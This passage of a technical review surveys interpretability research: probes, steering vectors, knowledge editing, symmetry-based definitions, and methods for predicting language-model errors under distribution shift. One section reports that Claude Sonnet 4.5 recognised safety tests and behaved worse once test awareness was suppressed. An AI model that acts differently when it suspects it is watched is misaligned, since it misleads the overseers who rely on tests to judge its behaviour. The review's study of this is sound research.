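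For eight tasks, they also tested the probes on altered data, for example with the text in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Ordinary logistic regression on the activations usually generalised better than probes on autoencoder features, though we would expect the opposite if those features matched real concepts. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also got a negative result when they used sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data.

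Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the reason for the failures in three of the tasks. A probe for the phrase "living room" used eight features, one of which seemed to respond to materials for scientific experiments. The researchers had a language model rank the features by relevance, taking into account how the data would be altered. In two of the tasks, a probe with only the top feature did better on the altered data than one with all eight, by 0.02 and 0.05 in AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. In the third task, they concluded that the probe needed all eight features. Irrelevant correlations therefore explain some of the failures but not all.

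### Steering vectors on other prompts

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of a steering vector varies greatly from one input to another, even on inputs like those used to create it. Vectors often generalised well to changed prompts, but for several concepts, reasonable changes made them fail.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews these experiments, which used two chat models from 2023. On a substantial share of inputs, the vectors had the opposite of the intended effect, partly because the models preferred certain answers, such as "A" over "B", whatever the question. Steering had less effect when the researchers added instructions to the prompt, and it generalised best where the model already tended to behave as desired. The same behaviours were hard to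 steer in both models, which suggests that the data matter more than the model.

An average can hide these reversals. If a vector raises the probability of the intended answer by 0.4 on 70% of prompts and lowers it by 0.4 on the rest, the average effect is +0.16. A paper could correctly report that the vector works, even though it makes the intended answer less likely on 30% of prompts.

The vector with the largest effect on one kind of prompt may also be less reliable on others. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compares function vectors, built from the parts of a model with the greatest causal effect on a task, with concept vectors, built from parts that respond similarly to the same concept in different formats. One task was to give the opposite of a word. When the vectors came from the same kind of English prompt as the test, function vectors had the larger effect. When they came from French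 or multiple-choice prompts, function vectors often worked less well, while concept vectors more often kept their smaller benefit. The laboratory reading in the hospital example had the same drawback when used as a predictor.

### Edits and paraphrases

Knowledge editing changes a model so that it gives a new answer to a factual question, often by altering a small number of weights. Giving the new answer to the original wording does not show that the model has replaced the fact. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) describes stricter tests, using prompts such as "Tim Cook, who works for". The edited model must mention the new employer and avoid the old one for up to 50 tokens (words or parts of words), because some models give the new answer first and then return to the old one. It must also do this when other text precedes the prompt, and when the wording changes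 to "who is employed by". Its answers about other people's employers must stay the same.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) argues that edits may work like adversarial attacks, by finding a hidden shortcut to the desired output with as little change as possible. That would explain why edits are fragile. It would also make them similar to the steering vector (0, 1) above, which controls the output without changing what the network normally uses.

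Joshi and colleagues state without qualification that model edits revert on paraphrases, but the title of the paper they cite describes a benchmark of specificity, meaning whether an edit leaves other facts unchanged. Newer methods also handle paraphrases better. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) reports an improvement of about 10% on paraphrased questions over an earlier method that also uses step-by-step reasoning. Failure on paraphrases is therefore a weakness of particular methods, and the better results do not depend on locating where a model stores a fact.

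### Judging methods by what they achieve

Some researchers have drawn a different conclusion from these failures than Joshi and colleagues did. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. They now start with a real goal, such as catching a deceptive model, which they call a "North Star". They then choose a proxy task, a measurable problem on which success should indicate progress towards that goal. They try simple methods first and keep whatever works.

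The main argument for this is the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 improving them on measures such as reconstruction error, but learned little about whether the autoencoders were useful. Tests on practical tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that probes based on autoencoder features would generalise better. This was mostly false, and the team then gave autoencoders a lower priority. It still considers them useful for discovering things that nobody was looking for.

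Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, but it had become good at recognising tests. In a successful use of interpretability, researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, and misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal, which they describe as an identifiability requirement. The Sonnet example supports their point. The experiment measured how often the model misbehaves when researchers subtract the vector, as a proxy for how often it would misbehave if it did not suspect a test. If the vector also carries some of the model's general caution, subtracting it could cause additional misbehaviour, and 8% would overestimate the rate without suspicion. Subtracting other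 vectors of the same size would help to check this.

The other example from Joshi and colleagues is less convincing. They describe the failure of autoencoder probes under distribution shift as a failure of identification, which their theory makes "predictable rather than surprising". But the probes that did better used raw activations, which do not come with unique features either, and by their own account a classifier does not need unique features. The autoencoder may instead have discarded useful information. A proxy task, rather than an identifiability theorem, revealed the problem, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their framework can predict such failures in advance.

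The two positions are closer than the debate suggests. Nanda and colleagues warn that optimising for a proxy can defeat its purpose, as with a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, and they advise testing on other distributions. They also accept a falsifiable prediction about a model's internals as a proxy task. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong, agrees with their general approach but objects that they do not explain how a researcher would notice that a proxy has stopped tracking the goal. Naming the estimand helps because it indicates what would have to change for this to happen. In the Sonnet example, that is the vector's effect on anything other than awareness of tests.

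### Defining interpretability by symmetries

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, propose a formal definition instead of a practical test. A symmetry is a transformation that leaves some property unchanged. They call a model interpretable for a given user if it has four:

- Inference equivariance: the user can predict the model's outputs.
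- Information invariance: the model keeps only the information in the input that matters for the task.
- Concept-closure invariance: the model's variables mean the same as the user's words for them.
- Structural invariance: the model belongs to a class of functions that the user can reason about, such as linear ones.

The first condition means that translating the input and then applying the user's mental model gives the same answer as running the model and translating its output:

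τ_Y( model(x) ) = user's model( τ_X(x) ).

This condition resembles the definition of causal abstraction without the interventions, so on its own it would be satisfied by either of the two PriceTag algorithms, which give the same answers on ordinary inputs. Checking it directly is also impractical, since there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of even 10 by 10 pixels. The other three conditions are meant to make the check manageable and to rule out misleading translations, but they also exclude many current methods. For example, sparse autoencoders fail the fourth condition because the network that uses their features can combine them in any way.

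Joshi and colleagues object that Barbiero and colleagues do not explain how a broken symmetry leads to a practical failure. They also argue that insisting on human concepts risks a streetlight effect, in which researchers overlook anything the model uses that does not match a human concept.

A sequel has partly answered the first objection. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) turn symmetries into scores and apply them to existing models. In one test, they made copies of a handwritten digit in increasingly deep red and had three vision-language models rank them by redness. The rankings mostly disagreed with one another and often with the true order. Two of the models sometimes changed their answer when the images swapped places. This failure matters because developers use such models to label training data. The researchers obtained a perfect ranking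 from one model without retraining it, by matching each image to the nearest of a set of ordered examples inside its image encoder. The encoder therefore had the information, but the model's answers did not reflect it.

In another test, Barbiero and colleagues compared the small changes that would affect a language model's answer with those that would affect its written reasoning. On a scale where 0 means the answer depends only on what the reasoning captures and 1 means the two are unrelated, Qwen2.5 scored above 0.8. They conclude that the written reasoning does not explain the answer. Joshi and colleagues would count this as first-rung evidence, because it measures local sensitivity. Rewriting the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes would test the claim more directly.

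The second objection still stands, and results from the sequel reinforce it. Barbiero and colleagues trained small language models on simple stories, with 623 labelled concepts. When a model had to predict each word from these concepts alone, its perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) was more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Most of the difference disappeared when they added a residual, a second path for information that the concepts leave out. The human concepts therefore lacked much of what determines the next word. The researchers' best design lets a user switch off the residual to see what the concepts contribute alone, but it does not make the residual any easier to understand.

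## Predicting a language model's errors on unfamiliar inputs

If a researcher has found the internal variable that produces a model's right answers, that variable's state on a new input should help predict whether the model's answer is right. This would be useful after deployment, when most inputs have no labels. Huang and colleagues tested the idea in 2025 by locating variables on familiar inputs, then using them to predict which answers would be right after a change of language, wording or format. They assumed that a model that consistently gets a task right uses one systematic method, so its answer is more likely to be wrong when it fails to carry out that method.

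### Two ways to use a located variable

One of their tasks, indirect object identification, resembles Sutter and colleagues' naming task. If Anna and Ben were working at the library and Anna decided to give a book to someone, the right answer is Ben. The inner variable, V, records whether the right name came first or second. Huang and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find the activations that hold V, training it on examples the model had answered correctly.

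Now suppose the names are those of Chinese poets, in Chinese characters. Li Bai and Du Fu are at the library, and Li Bai gives away the book. Counterfactual simulation estimates whether the model's answer is right as follows:

1. Run the model on this test input and record the activations that hold V. Work out what V should be, either from the input or from the model's answer. Here it should be "second".
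2. Run the model on a verified input, a familiar one that it answers correctly, and overwrite V with the recorded activations. If Ben gives Anna the book, the usual answer is Anna, the first name. With V set to "second", it should change to Ben.
3. Repeat this with other verified inputs.
4. Count how often the expected answer appears.

If 19 of 20 runs give the expected answer, the score is 0.95. If the Chinese names have left V unclear and only 11 runs give that answer, the score is 0.55, and the model is more likely to answer the test input incorrectly.

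The count estimates how strongly V alone determines the output Y. Let B stand for the background variables, meaning everything in the activations at that place except V. Then

P(Y | V) = Σ_b P(Y | V, b) · P(b | V) ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ P(Y | V = v_test, B = bᵢ),

where b₁ to b_k come from k verified inputs. The researcher pairs v_test with these backgrounds at random, so P(b | V) is simply P(b), and an ordinary average is enough. The model's own confidence in its answer is like a single term of this sum, with the unfamiliar background of the test input. Averaging over familiar backgrounds removes anything odd about the test input that has not affected V.

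Working out the expected value from the input can also hide errors. Suppose V is correct, but the model makes a mistake later, when it copies out the Chinese name. The score will be high despite the error. Taking the expected value from the model's answer would reveal this error, but would miss cases where V is clearly wrong and the model's answer follows it.

Value probing avoids the extra runs. The researcher trains a linear classifier to distinguish the values of V in verified examples, then uses the probability of the most likely value as the score. A test input that the classifier labels "second" with a probability of 0.97 gets a score of 0.97, and one near the boundary between two values gets a score close to 0.5. Huang and colleagues also expected low scores for activations unlike any in the verified set. But with two classes, the score rises with distance from the boundary, so activations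 that do not function as any value of V in the rest of the network can still get a high score.

Unlike an ordinary correctness probe, which learns to separate right answers from wrong ones, neither method needs examples of wrong answers. Such examples are scarce when a model is accurate.

### Five tasks and ten shifts

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues chose shifts that clearly lowered the model's accuracy without changing what the task required.

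| Task | What the model has to do | Shifts | Accuracy on familiar inputs | Accuracy after each shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Give the name that appears only once | Chinese names; reworded prompt | 98% | 83%; 71% |
| PriceTag | Judge whether a price lies between two bounds | Another currency symbol; typing errors | 96% | 91%; 80% |
| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | Prompt in another language; different worked examples | 90% | 86%; 78% |
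| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | Options labelled Alfa, Bravo and so on; a misleading fifth option | 65% | 60%; 55% |
| UnlearnHP | Obey an instruction to feign ignorance of Harry Potter | Longer passages; reworded question | 97% | 96%; 92% |

They tuned every method on familiar data only and tested it on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They measured how often a random right answer outscored a random wrong one (AUC-ROC), so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

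Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 shifts and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage was especially large when the names were in Chinese.

| Method | Familiar names | Chinese names |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Model's confidence, four versions | 0.870–0.935 | 0.671–0.767 |
| Correctness probe on the last word of the prompt | 0.822 | 0.607 |
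| Correctness probe on the located variable | 0.914 | 0.806 |
| Value probing | 0.804 | 0.611 |

Comparing the two correctness probes is the cleanest test of whether causal variables are more reliable, because the probes differ only in which activations they use. In MMLU and UnlearnHP, the located variable is at the last word of the prompt, so the comparison is not very informative for those tasks. Over the six shifts in the other three tasks, the probe on the located variable averaged 0.81 and the probe on the last word averaged 0.70, so knowing where the model computes its answer helped even without simulation.

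In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues varied the strength of the shift. They began each RAVEL prompt with two worked examples from the same country. The next table gives the AUC-ROC of the best version of confidence and of simulation.

| Country in both examples | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| India | 85% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
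| Panama | 78% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.74 | 0.93 |

When the examples barely affected accuracy, confidence predicted errors just as well as simulation and took much less computation. Simulation was worth the extra computation only after a stronger shift, as with the causal predictors in the hospital example.

An error predictor with a high AUC-ROC can still raise many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose that, at a given threshold, it flags 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 90% of the flagged answers are wrong, but this falls to about 32% if the model errs on only 5% of inputs.

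### Tasks without a known algorithm

On familiar MMLU questions, simulation scored 0.79 and confidence 0.81. The questions range from international law to abstract algebra, and the only variable Huang and colleagues could specify for every subject was the position of the chosen option. This variable can't be used to detect gaps in the model's knowledge, because a model that has learned a false fact about algebra can choose option B as decisively as one that has learned the correct fact. It should be more useful when something disturbs the choice between options. When the researchers added a fifth option stating that the correct answer was A, simulation scored 0.81 and confidence 0.77.

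In UnlearnHP, where the researchers could also specify only part of the mechanism, confidence did better than simulation on longer passages (0.93 against 0.86). Simulation did better on the reworded question (0.77 against 0.74).

The method works best on tasks with a known algorithm, where people need it least. Anyone who can write down the algorithm for PriceTag, for example, can compute the right answer with a short program. Huang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, more useful applications in structured text, such as medical records in which a model inserts references to source data.

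The computation required is another obstacle, because simulation repeats the forward passes for each verified input. For PriceTag, the researchers generated 98 tokens per answer, so checking one answer against ten verified inputs would take 980 more. They did not run simulation on a 70-billion-parameter model for this reason. On a 13-billion-parameter model, simulation scored 0.88 on familiar RAVEL prompts, while confidence scored at most 0.65. But simulation's score depended on a rule for extracting the country from the output, and it fell to 0.61 when the researchers scored the first few tokens instead.

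### A test on judging code

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) comes closest to a replication. Campos and colleagues had two larger models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write programs and then judge with a single "Yes" or "No" whether each one was correct. The judgements were poor, with a balanced accuracy of 57% to 74%, so knowing which to trust would be valuable. The located variable was the model's internal assessment of the program. Campos and colleagues trained each predictor on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested it on the other two. The scores are again AUC-ROC.

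| Method | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Correctness probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Value probing | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

On Qwen3-Coder, value probing beat the best non-causal method by 0.04 on average, a statistically significant difference. Probes on random subspaces of the same size did much worse, so the gain came from the directions the search found, not from using fewer dimensions. On gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better than the best alternative.

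The gain on Qwen3-Coder also came mainly from recognising problems on which the model's verdicts are often wrong. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, all the trained methods scored about 0.62, and the causal ones lost their advantage. The causal methods also had no advantage when the task was to predict whether a program would pass its tests rather than whether the model's verdict was right.

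Errors were harder to predict after a change of benchmark than after a change of language. When trained on programming puzzles and tested on practical tasks that use software libraries, both causal methods scored below 0.5 on Qwen3-Coder, which is worse than guessing. When trained on the practical tasks and tested on the puzzles, they scored 0.68 and 0.70, close to the 0.67 of plain confidence.

Simulation was no better than value probing on Qwen3-Coder, although it needed 16 extra forward passes per program. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, simulation was usually much better. The results may differ because the variable in the Qwen3-Coder experiment is already the answer, "Yes" or "No", so the rest of the network has little left to compute from it. In indirect object identification, the model still has to turn a position into a name.

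### Strong causes that predict little

Huang and colleagues found that, on familiar inputs, variables with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally predicted correctness better. This pattern did not always hold near 100%, where some variables in early layers controlled the answer almost perfectly but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right.

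Suppose V is always correct and every error occurs later, when the model copies out a name in an unfamiliar script. Moving V's value from one English example to another always has the expected effect, so interchange accuracy is 100%. But V has the same values in right and wrong runs, so a probe on V can't identify the wrong runs better than chance.

A variable that comes after the error can be just as uninformative. Campos and colleagues found subspaces in the later layers of gpt-oss with an interchange accuracy of 91–95% but an AUC-ROC in a new language of only 0.52–0.58, no better than that of random subspaces. These layers may hold the verdict that the model is about to give, whether right or wrong. Subspaces in two earlier layers had an interchange accuracy of only 54–64% but predicted better, with an AUC-ROC of 0.56–0.68. In Qwen3-Coder, however, late layers with an interchange accuracy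 of 95% remained informative, so depth alone does not explain the difference.

Interchange accuracy shows that a variable controls the answer, but a separate test is needed to show that the variable's state differs between right and wrong answers. Both groups of researchers therefore recommend also checking predictions on held-out data. A user who has labels only for familiar inputs can run that check only on those inputs, and a subspace that passes may still fail to predict errors on unfamiliar ones.

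### Disagreement between a variable and the answer

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, studied errors where a model has the right information but does not use it. Their prompts paired eight nouns with eight actions, added a block of random tokens, and asked for the action that went with one of the nouns. They trained a probe to read the right action from the activations and gave each answer the score

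c = +p if the probe and the model agree, and −p if they disagree,

where p is the probe's confidence. If the probe reads "repair" with a confidence of 0.9 and the model answers "deliver", the score is −0.9. Across 16 models with up to 14 billion parameters, this score improved AUC-ROC by 0.079 over the model's own confidence. The probe's confidence alone added almost nothing, because the probe was often right when the model was wrong. With new words, new distracting text or a different amount of it, the advantage over confidence averaged 0.10 in six models. The score was not clearly better than the entropy of the model's output, a measure of uncertainty that needs no probe.

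Ravulapalli and colleagues then tested whether the model could use the information the probe had found. When the probe and the model disagreed, the researchers steered the model's activations towards the probe's answer. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by an average of 17 percentage points, and steering in a random direction corrected fewer errors. In a separate replication on four smaller models, steering towards the probe's answer corrected at most 19% of errors, and even steering towards the right answer corrected at most 38%.

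### Errors in step-by-step reasoning

Although gpt-oss is a reasoning model, Campos and colleagues made it answer at once, because reasoning would have taken about 1,100 tokens per program and changed where they read the activations. Their results therefore do not show whether the methods can predict errors that arise during long reasoning.

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) checked each reasoning step written by Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary chat model. They replaced parts of the network with transcoders, which imitate a component's output using a small number of active features. For each step, they drew an attribution graph showing how strongly features influenced one another and the output. They then trained a classifier to detect wrong steps from statistics of the graph, such as the number of active features and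 the density of connections.

On arithmetic, this classifier reached an AUC-ROC of 0.92, compared with 0.76 for the best alternative. But when trained on arithmetic and tested on school word problems, it scored 0.57, below the 0.63 of a method that used only the model's output. The graphs describe causal influence, but the link between their statistics and errors is a correlation, which can change from task to task. Training on all three tasks together raised the score on word problems to 0.71.

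Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to correct individual errors. When evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model multiplied 7 by 14 before finishing the addition. Setting one feature associated with multiplication to zero made it add first and reach the right answer, 147. This is good evidence about the cause of that one error, but they say the method takes too much computation for practical checking. *CodeCircuit* (2026) reports that similar graphs correlate with the correctness of generated code in several programming languages.

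### Prediction without a causal variable

Some of the best predictions for larger models are made without locating a causal variable. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) examined reworded MMLU questions in Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B. It combined the model's margin between answers on the original question with measures of how far the rewording moved the activations and how much later layers amplified the change. Compared with using the margin alone, this raised AUC-ROC from 0.87 to 0.95 for Qwen and from 0.79 to 0.91 for Gemma. The method requires running the model on the original question, so it suits robustness tests better than monitoring entirely new inputs.

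*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that linear probes could predict a model's success on mathematics and coding problems before it had written anything. Campos and colleagues found the same for programs by Qwen3-Coder in a familiar programming language, where a probe given only the problem did as well as one also given the solution. Such probes probably detect which problems are hard for the model, which is enough to decide where to focus checking but not to choose between two solutions to the same problem.

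Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, challenged the view that only interventions can explain a model's behaviour. They trained small transformers to classify strings of brackets using examples that fitted more than one rule. They could predict how the networks would behave on new strings just by observing their attention patterns.

The directions that predict best across settings may also differ from those with the most useful causal effect. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes to separate true statements from false ones in several domains. A probe trained on all the domains worked well in each. But when they steered Llama-3.1-8B along a direction shared by all domains, the model's preference for right answers over wrong ones fell, while steering along most of the domain-specific directions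 increased it. The effects were small, and the test covered only factual questions.

This result conflicts less with Huang and colleagues' than it may seem, because Ying and colleagues found the shared direction using labelled data from every domain, whereas Huang and colleagues had labels only for familiar inputs. A researcher with labels from many settings can directly select variables that generalise across them. A variable's causal role is most useful as a guide when the new setting has no labels. The evidence that it helps in that case is strong for simple tasks with known algorithms but mixed for judging code.
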